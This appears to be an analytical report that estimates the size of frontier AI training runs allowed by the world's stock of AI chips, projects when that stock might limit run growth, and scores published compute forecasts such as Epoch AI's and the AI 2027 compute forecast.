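Epoch AI now thinks developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate. If a run lasts 8.6 months and always has the same share of a stock that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will perform 1.4 times as many operations as a run that keeps the chips it started with. Over 100 days, the gain is only about 14%.

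Developers can also resume training an old model with better methods instead of starting again, since they regularly save models during training, as commenters on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* pointed out. In that case, only improvements that require a fresh start should count towards *g*. If half of algorithmic progress, measured by its continuous rate, could be applied to a model already in training, *g* would fall to 0.85 and the best run length would rise to 14 months.

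Another commenter replied that continuing a run has drawbacks. New chips have different amounts of memory and support different number formats, so a model designed for older chips may use them poorly. He cited OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 while OpenAI kept changing its design. A new version trained from scratch with the final design needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. But OpenAI couldn't have started with that design, because it had learned what worked during the first run.

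Developers now often add reinforcement learning to an existing pretrained model, and train a new one from scratch when they have a substantially better design. A model's training can therefore extend over many months, even if no single stage lasts more than three or four.

Based on documented cases, the best estimate for the main stage of an ordinary frontier run in late 2026 is 90 to 100 days. About nine months is reasonable for an all-out effort, and a run longer than a year would require a developer to give up a lot of algorithmic progress. Extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months multiplies the bound on training compute by 2.9, while raising utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles it.

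## How large a run does the present stock allow, and how fast does that limit grow?

At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips was enough for a training run of about 1.7e27 FLOP, if the leading developer divided its chips among uses much as developers usually do. By September 2026, the operating stock and the size of the run it allowed had both roughly doubled. A developer that put most of its chips into a single run of almost nine months could reach about 3e28 FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP.

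### An ordinary run at the end of 2025

About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. If one developer had 10% of them and gave 30% of its chips to one run, the run had 480,000 H100e. The rest of the calculation is:

- Peak speed at 16 bits: 480,000 × 1e15 = 4.8e20 FLOP/s
- Useful speed at 40% utilisation: 4.8e20 × 0.4 = 1.92e20 FLOP/s
- Total over 100 days: 1.92e20 × 8.64 million seconds = 1.7e27 FLOP

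A training run at 8-bit precision would total 3.3e27 FLOP if utilisation stayed at 40%, but utilisation would probably fall to about 30%, reducing the total to 2.5e27 FLOP.

Two of these inputs, run share and utilisation, are at the high end of normal practice. Documented run shares go as low as about 10%, and utilisation in recent pretraining runs has been as low as 20%. With those values, the total falls from 1.7e27 to 2.8e26 FLOP, a sixth as much. So 1.7e27 FLOP is a large run in ordinary times, and many developers would train something smaller.

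### The latest stock, and an all-out effort

Sales projections put the operating stock at about 33 million H100e in September 2026. With the same shares, a run would use 990,000 H100e and reach 3.4e27 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 90% of the roughly 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, the largest single site in mid-2026.

Suppose the developer makes an all-out effort, with 16% of the world's stock and 60% of that share in one run. The run then uses 9.6% of the stock, or about 3.2 million H100e. The developer could also train for 8.6 months, after which extending the run is no longer worthwhile.

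| Case | Operating stock | Share used by the run | Run length | Total at 16 bits | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, end of 2025 | 16 million H100e | 3% | 100 days | 1.7e27 | 3× |
| Ordinary, September 2026 | 33 million H100e | 3% | 100 days | 3.4e27 | 7× |
| All-out, September 2026 | 33 million H100e | 9.6% | 100 days | 1.1e28 | 22× |
| All-out, September 2026 | 33 million H100e | 9.6% | 8.6 months | 2.9e28 | 57× |

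All four rows assume 40% utilisation. In the last row, a share of 6% to 16% of the world's chips gives a range of 1.8e28 to 4.8e28 FLOP. If the developer kept adding new chips as the stock grew, the central figure would rise to about 4e28 FLOP. If instead the run reached only 20% utilisation, which is quite possible for a run spread over many sites, the central figure would fall to 1.4e28 FLOP.

These totals are for runs that start in September 2026. The long all-out run would end in June 2027, so its total doesn't apply to models already on sale. A 100-day run that finished in September started in June, when about 26 million H100e were operating, and its ordinary limit was 2.7e27 FLOP.

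### The largest known run

When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, roughly 9 million H100e were operating. The ordinary calculation gives a limit of 9e26 FLOP for a training run on that stock, and Grok 4's run used about half of that.

The estimate for Grok 4 also fits xAI's hardware at the time. Colossus 1 had reached 200,000 H100e by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, 5e26 operations would take 72 days at that site. The run would take less time at 8 bits, and longer if much of the total was reinforcement learning, which has lower utilisation.

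No larger public estimate seems to exist for any model released in 2026. In September 2026, a summary of findings on Epoch AI's website still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. This is weak evidence that nobody has trained a larger one, because the page may be out of date. It also listed New Carlisle as the largest data centre, with 700,000 H100e, although Colossus 2 had already passed it. Epoch AI also says that it has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

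Developers used to train well below the limit of even a single machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. It estimates the required speed by dividing each run's FLOP by its length and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. Part of the gap comes from number formats, because the comparison uses each system's fastest format and some developers trained in a slower one. For a 16-bit run on chips that also support 8 bits, the real gap was about five times. If xAI trained Grok 4 on all of Colossus 1 for ten weeks, it closed most of the remaining gap.

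### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose that, for each input to the calculation, a forecaster is 90% sure the true value is within a certain factor of the estimate. That factor is 1.5 for the stock, 2 for each of the developer share, the run share and the run length, and 1.3 for utilisation.

The result would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 1.3 × 2 = 15.6 only if every input were wrong by its full amount and in the same direction. Each input has a 5% chance of lying above its range, so if the errors are independent, all five do so about once in 3 million cases.

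A better method uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Independent errors in a sum partly cancel, so their squares add up rather than the errors themselves. If *f* is the factor for each input and *F* the factor for the result, then

*ln F = √(Σ (ln f)²)*

Here the squares add up to 1.67 and the square root is 1.29, so *F* is about 3.6. The ordinary run at the end of 2025 therefore has a 90% range of about 4.5e26 to 6e27 FLOP. The rule is exact if each input is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and is a fair approximation for other reasonable shapes.

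The squares also give each input's part in the total uncertainty.

| Input | Uncertainty factor | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Operating stock | 1.5 | 10% |
| Developer share | 2 | 29% |
| Run share | 2 | 29% |
| Utilisation | 1.3 | 4% |
| Run length | 2 | 29% |

The three inputs that depend on developers' decisions account for 86% of the total. A perfect count of the world's chips would only reduce the overall factor from 3.6 to 3.4, while knowing the run share exactly would reduce it to 3.0. Better sales data would therefore improve an estimate of the largest run today only slightly, though it would help more in estimating how fast the limit grows.

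An uncertainty factor of 1.3 for utilisation is probably too narrow. It suits a pretraining run on a familiar design, but not a run whose reinforcement learning takes up an unknown share of the chip time. With a factor of 2 for utilisation, the overall uncertainty rises to a factor of 4.2.

### Errors that are not independent

Some of these errors tend to occur together, which can make the range wider or narrower.

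Errors in the stock and the developer share are usually in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e from the company's power use, not from the world's stock. If the stock is larger than 16 million, OpenAI's share is smaller, but it can still use the same number of chips. A forecaster who knows which developer to look at can therefore skip both inputs and start from that developer's capacity. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI, a factor of about 1.4. Starting from this estimate gives 1.8e27 FLOP for an ordinary run, with an overall uncertainty factor of 2.9 instead of 3.6. This works only for the present. A forecast for 2029 has to start from the stock, because nobody knows who will lead or how many chips the leader will have.

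The estimates of run share and run length can each be too high or too low. In ordinary times, a developer's budget links the two. For example, OpenAI's 2024 spending on final training runs would have paid for a single run on 27% of its chips for 100 days or on 13.5% for 200 days, with the same total compute. If someone assumes the wrong length but calculates the share from the budget, the error in the share offsets the error in the length. If the two errors cancel completely, the overall factor drops to 2.3.

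Both inputs rise together in an all-out effort, since a developer that diverts chips from its experiments and customers to a run will probably also let the run continue for longer. If the errors in the two inputs match completely, they act like a single input with a factor of 4, and the overall factor rises to 5.1. Calculating the ordinary and all-out cases separately is therefore clearer than covering both with one wide range.

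Utilisation also tends to fall as a run grows, which offsets part of any error in the number of chips.

### What has made training runs grow

The limit grows by the product of the growth in each of its inputs:

*growth of the bound = growth of the stock × growth of the developer share × growth of the run share × growth of utilisation × growth of run length × gain from shorter number formats*

Growth in the actual size of the largest runs is the same kind of product. Estimates of this growth vary with the models and years they cover.

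| Growth per year | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4× | AI models of many kinds | Since 2010 |
| 4.2× | Largest models of their time | Since 2018 |
| 5× (4 to 6) | Frontier language models | Since 2020 |

According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending, and less of it came from better hardware. Small differences in the growth rate have a large effect on forecasts, so after four years, training runs that grow 5 times a year would be twice as large as those that grow 4.2 times a year.

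All of these rates are faster than the growth of the stock. Nvidia's stock grew 2.3 times a year from 2019 to early 2025, so if frontier runs grew 5 times a year, the other inputs must have contributed a factor of about 2.2 a year. If we use 3.3 times a year for the stock instead, that factor falls to 1.5, but the 3.3 rate describes sales since 2022, a period that fits less well.

Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4 out of the 2.2. Rising utilisation may have contributed a factor of 1.1, and shorter number formats another 1.1. The remaining factor of about 1.3 a year would be the growth in the share of the world's chips that one run occupies, but it also includes the errors in all the other rates. If frontier runs grew by only a factor of 4 a year, the share hardly rose, and if they grew by a factor of 6, it rose by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

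Epoch AI has also broken down the growth of training compute directly, using records of individual frontier models from 2018 to about 2024.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Part of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The last column again uses logarithms because the three factors multiply. Each part is the logarithm of one factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms. Utilisation would account for about 7% if Epoch AI included it, but too few developers report it.

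Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured for training compute as a whole. The figures differ because some developers disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each trend comes from a different set of models. For the models with all three values, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Each factor's share of the growth also depends somewhat on which models count as the frontier. If the frontier is the five largest models at any time, instead of the ten largest, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

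The hardware used for a run became 2.4 times as powerful each year, through both more chips and faster chips. The stock of Nvidia chips grew at almost the same rate. On this evidence, the largest runs used a roughly constant share of the world's chips from 2018 to 2024, and their total compute grew faster than the stock mainly because they lasted longer.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* points to a rising share. By its method, the speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4 times a year and the speed of the fastest company-owned systems grew 3.0 times, but the difference is not statistically significant. Both rates include the gain from shorter number formats. Dividing 3.4 by that gain and by the growth of Nvidia's stock leaves about 1.3 a year, the same as the remainder above. However, the method fills in missing run lengths from a trend line, so it is less direct than Epoch AI's split.

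### When the stock would become the limit

Training runs can grow faster than the chip stock only by using a larger share of it, lasting longer or using the chips more efficiently, and each of these has a limit. A run can't use more than the whole stock, and developers are worse off if it lasts much longer than nine months. Switching to 8-bit formats can add little efficiency, because the major developers already use them widely.

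If runs grow by a factor *r* each year, the stock by a factor *s*, and the largest possible run is now *H* times the largest actual one, the room lasts for

*years = ln H ÷ ln (r ÷ s)*

For example, if the stock allows a run ten times as large as today's largest, and the ratio of the largest run to the stock doubles each year, runs will reach the limit after 3.3 years.

The current value of *H* depends on the size of the largest run now, which nobody outside the companies knows. One way to estimate it is to extend the trend. If frontier runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest would have reached about 3.4e27 FLOP in September 2026. That happens to equal the ordinary run for that month, so developers could have kept up with the trend without doing anything unusual. The all-out limit of 2.9e28 is 8.4 times higher. Using a larger share of the chips accounts for a factor of 3.2,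 and running for longer accounts for a factor of 2.6.

The next table gives the number of years from September 2026 until the largest run meets the all-out limit.

| Growth of the stock | Runs grow 4× a year | Runs grow 5× a year | Runs grow 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2× a year | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 2.5× a year | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3× a year | 7.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

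If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for recent sales, and training runs grow 5 times a year, the stock will begin to limit the size of runs in late 2029.

Even if the estimate of the all-out limit is 3.6 times too high or too low, this date shifts by only 1.9 years. The assumption about today's largest run matters more. If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4, the limit is 57 times the largest run instead of 8.4 times, and runs growing 5 times a year from now would not reach it until mid-2032.

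### If the stock grows more slowly

The stock is unlikely to keep growing 2.5 times a year for the whole period. From 2028 to 2030, limits on packaging and advanced wafers would probably allow the capacity sold to grow only about 1.8 to 2 times a year, even with enough money and electricity. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year until the end of 2027 and then doubles each year, the largest run would reach the limit around May 2029, about half a year sooner than with steady growth.

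A lack of money could slow the stock's growth earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to spend more, but lenders and shareholders then have more say in how fast spending grows. If spending on chips stayed flat after 2026, the stock would grow about 1.8 times in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028, and runs that kept growing 5-fold a year would reach the limit in late 2028. Runs would probably grow more slowly in that case, though, because developers could no longer raise their spending on chips.

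Training runs may reach their maximum worthwhile length before they reach the limit on the number of chips. Extending the trend, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The dates above already allow for this, since the all-out limit assumes an 8.6-month run. While runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the computing power behind a run has to grow 3.6 times a year to keep total growth at 5 times. Once runs stop getting longer, computing power has to grow the full 5 times a year. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, but that developers could also respond by building clusters faster or training across more of them.

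The leading developers' supplies of computing power are growing about as fast as this would require, or somewhat slower. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing by a factor of 4 a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's by a factor of 3. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, Anthropic's supply grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year and OpenAI's by 3.9. OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and if that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power supply will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2025. With chips also becoming more efficient, its computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year. To keep its runs growing by a factor of 5 a year, OpenAI would have to increase the product of its run share and run length by a factor of 1.5 a year.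 Starting from a run share of 30% and a length of 100 days, it would reach 80% and 8.6 months after about five years.

A single site could be enough for the largest training run for longer than these figures suggest. On the 5-fold trend, the largest run at the start of 2028 would take about 2.6e28 FLOP. Meta's Hyperion site, with a planned 3.7 million H100e by then, could perform that in 200 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. But Meta would have to use the whole site for that one run, and a year later no planned site would be large enough for the largest run.

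Once runs reach the limit, they grow as fast as the stock, which on the path above means doubling each year instead of growing fivefold. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies can train new models even with a fixed amount of computing. To avoid the slowdown, the world would have to make far more chips. For the flow of chips to quadruple every year while each dollar buys 1.3 times as much as the year before, spending would have to triple every year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

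### Why developers may stop sooner

The calculation assumes that developers want ever larger runs, but they may decide that a run is large enough long before they run out of chips. OpenAI, for example, chose a smaller final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Customers also compete for the same chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that a computing shortage was likely near if trends continued, particularly for AI agents that work through very long texts. In a shortage, a developer gives up more revenue for each chip-hour it uses for training instead of selling to customers. The shortage also raises the revenue that pays for new chips, so its effect on training isn't entirely negative, but in the short run a developer with too few chips for its customers has a strong reason to keep its training runs small.

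Practical difficulties may have slowed growth in training compute before. Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grew faster in the early years of deep learning, then slowed once runs passed about 1e22 FLOP. It suggests, though not confidently, that researchers could at first enlarge their runs on small clusters, but later needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. If that is right, a similar slowdown could follow when runs outgrow the largest single site. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two unusually large game-playing systems from the early period. Including them would make growth look even faster before their release and slower afterwards.

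Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI progress disappoints and investment levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction, which cost around $10 billion each. In that scenario, the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, compared with $200 billion if past growth of about 3x a year continues. At the same prices and run length, the largest run would be about a seventh as large.

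If spending on a single run merely stopped rising, the stock of chips would never limit the size of runs. Runs could still grow by about 1.35 times a year through cheaper computing and 1.4 times through longer training. Together these give growth of 1.9 times a year at first, and 1.35 times once runs reach nine months and stop getting longer. A stock that grows 2 to 2.5 times a year would outpace both rates.

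The main argument against this scenario is that developers have kept raising their spending on runs since 2010, through many changes of method. But for most of that time, even the largest runs were cheap compared with what their developers could afford, so the record is weaker evidence about runs that cost tens of billions of dollars and take chips away from paying customers. Late 2028 to late 2029 is therefore best read as the earliest likely time for the world's stock of chips to limit the largest run, and spending decisions could easily slow the growth of that run before then.

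## What have published models forecast, and how have they fared?

Published forecasts of the world's stock of AI chips have been fairly accurate, though recently they have been too low. Forecasts of how much of that stock goes into one training run have been less accurate. Most of them can't be scored yet because they cover the years from 2027 to 2031.

### A ceiling for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the world's chip factories would allow by 2030. Factories were making between 100,000 and 330,000 of the most advanced wafers a month, and Epoch AI expected output to grow by 5% to 20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030. About 20% of them would go to data-centre GPUs. Within that limit, the number of GPUs made each year would grow by 30% to 100%, at the same rate as packaging and memory, and each year's chips would be 44% faster than the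 last. Under these assumptions the wafer limit made little difference by 2030, so the result depends mostly on packaging and memory.

All the chips together could then perform 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP a year. Epoch AI assumed that one run would use 26% of the chips and last two to nine months. Its median estimates for the run were 100 million H100e (range 20 to 400 million) and 9e29 FLOP (range 1e29 to 5e30).

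The median is consistent with 8-bit training at 40% utilisation:

- Peak speed at 8 bits: 100 million × 2e15 = 2e23 FLOP/s
- Useful speed at 40% utilisation: 8e22 FLOP/s
- Time needed: 9e29 ÷ 8e22 = 11 million seconds, or 130 days

That is a little over four months, near the middle of the assumed range. At 16 bits the same run would take almost nine months.

If 100 million H100e are 26% of the world's chips, the world has about 385 million H100e. This total is the one to compare with other forecasts of the stock, and it is separate from the earlier figure of nearly 100 million H100e that the world would need to keep training runs on trend.

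The ends of the range imply world stocks of 77 million and 1.5 billion H100e. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, these stocks would perform 1.9e30 and 3.9e31 FLOP a year, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's global range. That range therefore already accounts for utilisation, and multiplying it by 40% again would give bounds 2.5 times too small.

Epoch AI drew each input from a probability distribution and correlated some of the inputs. One of these correlations seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasons that developers will train for longer if chips are scarce, but its model sets a correlation of +0.5 between the length of runs and growth in chip production. Many chips and long runs therefore tend to occur together, which widens the forecast range for the largest run. A negative correlation, which would match the reasoning, would narrow it.

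### An economy that decides how many chips to buy

*GATE* (2025), an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, doesn't take the growth of the stock as given. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment, aiming for the most valuable path of consumption over time. More computing power automates more work, which raises output and pays for more chips. The stock follows a simple rule:

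*yearly change in the stock = spending on chips × computing power per dollar − 30% × stock*

The 30% depreciation rate is much larger than the retirement losses calculated earlier. If sales grow steadily, the stock is *r ÷ (r + 0.3)* times what it would be without depreciation, where *r* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Depreciation therefore makes the stock 25% smaller if sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and 43% smaller if they grow by a factor of 1.5. *GATE* bases the rate partly on obsolescence, which lowers a chip's value, but an obsolete chip still performs as many operations as when it was new. Obsolescence reduces the stock only when the owner switches the chip off.

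Buying chips quickly also costs more, because factories and suppliers need time to expand. If *x* is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then

*cost per unit ÷ normal cost = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)*

where *a* and *χ* set how steeply the cost rises. *GATE* considers values of *χ* above 2. As an illustration, take *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3. Adding half as much capacity as already exists then costs about 1.6 times the normal price per unit, and adding one and a half times as much costs 3.25 times. The planner therefore spreads purchases over several years even when it wants far more chips. Most other models express the same limit as a fixed growth rate for packaging or memory.

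*GATE* treats training as a single run to which the planner continuously adds computing power. This is a reasonable shortcut while growth is fast, since the latest additions make up most of the total. If the computing power used for training grows at the rate *r*, the largest run equals *1/r* years of training at the current speed. That is 8.7 months when growth is fourfold a year, close to the longest run that developers would find worthwhile. But the length rises to 17 months when growth is twofold a year, and has no limit once growth stops.

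*GATE*'s single planner has no competitors, so everything the world spends on training goes into one run and the developer share is in effect 100%. The run's size is given in "effective" FLOP, which count better algorithms as extra computing, so it isn't directly comparable with a training bound in ordinary FLOP. *GATE* is an interactive tool whose results depend on what the user assumes about automation, research and costs, so it has no single forecast of the chip stock to score. Its division of computing between training and other uses can still be compared with what developers do.

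### A forecast for each year to 2027

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, from April 2025, makes yearly predictions. It multiplies growth in the silicon area of the AI chips produced (1.65 times a year) by growth in speed per unit of area (1.35 times), which gives about 2.2. Dean rounds this to 2.25.

The factor of 1.65 comes from packaging and memory. Dean expected the capacity for each to double every year, but thought harder manufacturing would reduce that growth by a factor of 1.2. Dean did not expect wafers to limit production before 2028, because AI chips had used only about 3% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2023. From then on, Dean expected wafers to slow the growth in chip production to a factor of about 1.25 a year.

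On this path the world makes 11 million H100e in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The stock reaches 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. All production up to then adds up to 105 million, 5 million more than the stock. Dean assumes that chips last four years, and retiring them at that age would account for about that difference.

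Dean then calculates the training runs of the scenario's fictional leading company. The next table repeats the calculation for the company's first three models, using 16-bit speeds.

| Model and training period | World stock × company's share × training share | H100e in the run | FLOP at 30% utilisation | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0, October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million × 6% × 40% | 240,000 | 1.5e27 | 2.0e27 |
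| Agent-1, July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million × 9% × 40% | 648,000 | 4.1e27 | 5.4e27 |
| Agent-2, April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million × 14% × 36% | 1.9 million | 1.8e28 | 2.4e28 |

Dean's own figures of 1e27, 4e27 and 2e28 fit 30% utilisation better than 40%. The 30% blends 35% during pretraining with 20% in later training. But the forecast's summary, which charts the company's growing computing power, uses 40%, so a reader who combines numbers from both parts can be wrong by a third.

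The two later models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, are each made by training an existing model with another 1e28 FLOP. By then the company has moved most of its chips to research done by AI systems, and training uses only 20% of its capacity at the end of 2027. Dean describes this part of the forecast as a best guess that depends on the scenario, whereas the forecasts of the chip stock and who uses it are based on public information.

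The 40% training share is poorly supported even for the past. Dean says it is consistent with OpenAI having used 100,000 H100s for four months of pretraining and another 100,000 for two and a half months of reinforcement learning in 2024, a total of 650,000 chip-months. But Dean also estimates that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s that year, or 3 million chip-months, so the two runs would have used only 22% of its computing power.

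### From a total to a number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross the thresholds that regulators use. They projected the total computing used for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning forecast that the total would grow 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the annual growth in computing used to train notable models from 2017 to 2023, and 3.4, the rate from Dean's forecast, which they gave three times as much weight. But Dean's 3.4 describes one leading company and includes a factor of 1.5 for that company's growing share of the stock. Kumar and Manning treat the 1.5 as growth in the share of the whole stock that is in use, which cannot continue for long because that share can't exceed 100%. They also swap the labels on Dean's 1.35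 and 1.65, which doesn't affect the product.

The combined rate of 4.1 is still reasonable for the companies that train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. But it is too high for the world as a whole, whose stock tripled in 2025.

To divide the training total among models, Kumar and Manning used a pattern from past releases. If *m* is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, models of that size or smaller together use a fraction *m^k* of the year's training total, with *k* close to 1. At *k* = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90%. A typical model in that group is about 0.32 times as large as the largest, so if the largest takes a share *L* of the year's total,

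*number of models in the group ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.32 × L)*

That is about 56 models when the largest takes 5% of the total, and between five and six when it takes 50%. Because the formula does not depend on the total, the forecast number of models near the frontier stays at 14 to 16 a year however fast the stock grows. The number above a fixed threshold rises quickly, with a median forecast of 81 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 45 to 148).

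The paper's inputs also imply that the largest run of 2025 would take about 3.6e26 FLOP. Notable models released in 2023 took about 1.35e26 FLOP in total, and two years of growth at 4.1 times a year brings that to 2.3e27 for 2025. The largest run would be about 16% of this total, the middle of the assumed range for *L*. Grok 4 is estimated at 5e26 FLOP, 1.4 times the implied figure. The same calculation gives 1.9e28 FLOP for the largest run of 2028.

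Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the result is weak evidence that it can predict future counts. The intervals were also wide. For the number of models above 1e23 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54.

A month later, Epoch AI forecast the same kind of count, but from spending rather than from a total for all AI. It multiplied the cost of the largest cluster by the computing power each dollar buys and by the length of the run. Its median was about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP at the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. The median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts used the same database of past models. Epoch AI used the supply of power and chips only as a check. It lowered its spending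 assumptions after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

The models disagree most about training's share of all computing.

| Year | Dean | Kumar and Manning | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 2027 | 30%, falling to 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 2028 | – | 30% | 70% |

Kumar and Manning took the *GATE* figures from its online version, and suggest that the training figures may include experiments. Raising the training share from 30% to 70% makes the training total 2.3 times as large. With *GATE*'s shares, Kumar and Manning forecast 105 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 81. Their appendix has an identical table for an unrelated test of how computing is spread across smaller models, so one of the two tables must be a mistake.

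### A 2026 forecast in gigawatts

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, measures the stock by the power of AI data centres. It projects growth from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had earlier estimated 435 GW by 2030. *Compute Forecast* projects slower growth because of supply limits, mainly in lithography. Its yearly growth factor falls from 2.2 now to 1.25 by 2031. If the factor falls by the same proportion each year, the stock grows about 12.5-fold over five years, from 30 GW to 375 GW, which is close to the forecast.

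Europe 2031 checks the forecast against Dylan Patel's figures for lithography machines. If every machine made parts for AI chips, the world could build 780 to 870 GW of new computing between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW with half of the machines. The forecast fits within what half of the machines could support, but only narrowly.

Comparing this with the other forecasts means converting it to H100e. A GB200 needs about 900 watts per H100e if a fifth of a data centre's power goes to cooling and other equipment. If that figure falls by a factor of 1.2 to 1.33 each year for new chips, the power added on Europe 2031's path would bring the stock to roughly 600 to 800 million H100e. That is about twice the stock implied by Epoch AI's median for 2030, and well within Epoch's range.

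Measuring AI computing capacity in gigawatts can be misleading when chips differ in efficiency. Europe 2031 notes that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI computing by power but only around 5% in H100e, because its chips use more electricity for the same work.

The starting point of 30 GW seems sound. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's first count needed over 10 GW. That covers only the chips' rated power, and Epoch AI says a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much, which comes to around 27 GW for 20 million H100e. Dean had forecast only 15 GW for the end of 2025, so the *AI 2027* forecast was much less accurate on electricity than on chips.

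### Forecasts of the stock against sales

The last column below gives Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold. The figures for 2026 and 2027 extend those estimates by assuming that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024.

| Date | Forecast of the stock (million H100e) | Forecaster | From Epoch AI's sales estimates (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 (estimated afterwards) | Dean | 6.9 |
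| End of 2025 | 18 | Dean | about 20 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | Dean | about 53 (projected) |
| End of 2027 | 100 | Dean | about 136 (projected) |
| 2030 | 385 (77 to 1,500) | Epoch AI, 2024 | – |
| 2031 | 600 to 800 (converted) | Europe 2031 | – |

Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 was about 10% below Epoch AI's later count, which included a complete final quarter. That difference is within the error of the sales estimates, and the forecast had looked slightly too high against Epoch AI's first count.

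Two larger errors also offset each other. Dean started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, about 23% more than Epoch AI's sales record, and forecast that the stock would grow 2.1 times in 2025, but it tripled. With the right starting point and the same growth, the forecast would have been about 15 million, more than a quarter too low. The forecast's accuracy for 2025 is therefore poor evidence that it will be accurate for 2026 and 2027, when the starting error matters less and the growth error keeps compounding. Based on current sales, the world passed 40 million H100e around September 2026, about three months before the date Dean forecast.

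Dean's growth forecast for 2025 was too low because it underestimated how much silicon would go into AI chips. Dean expected that amount to grow by a factor of 1.6, but Epoch AI later estimated that AI's use of advanced wafers grew by a factor of about 2.1. New computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.7, which implies that speed per wafer grew by a factor of about 1.3, close to Dean's 1.35. This split is rough, because some of the wafers made in 2025 went into chips sold later.

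Epoch AI's 2024 study also underestimated how much chip factories would produce. It cited TSMC's plan to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would give about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. The trade press now expects more than 130,000. The study's 20% limit on the growth of advanced wafer output was too low, since output grew by about half in 2025.

These errors mattered less because the study used wide ranges. Multiplying its growth in the number of chips by its 44% improvement in speed gives yearly growth in new capacity of 1.9 to 2.9 times, and the observed rate of 2.5 is in the upper half of that range. To reach the median of 385 million H100e at the end of 2030, the stock still has to grow 1.8 times a year from its level at the end of 2025. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the stock would pass 77 million, the lower end of the implied range, by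 about mid-2027, so the low end now looks too pessimistic.

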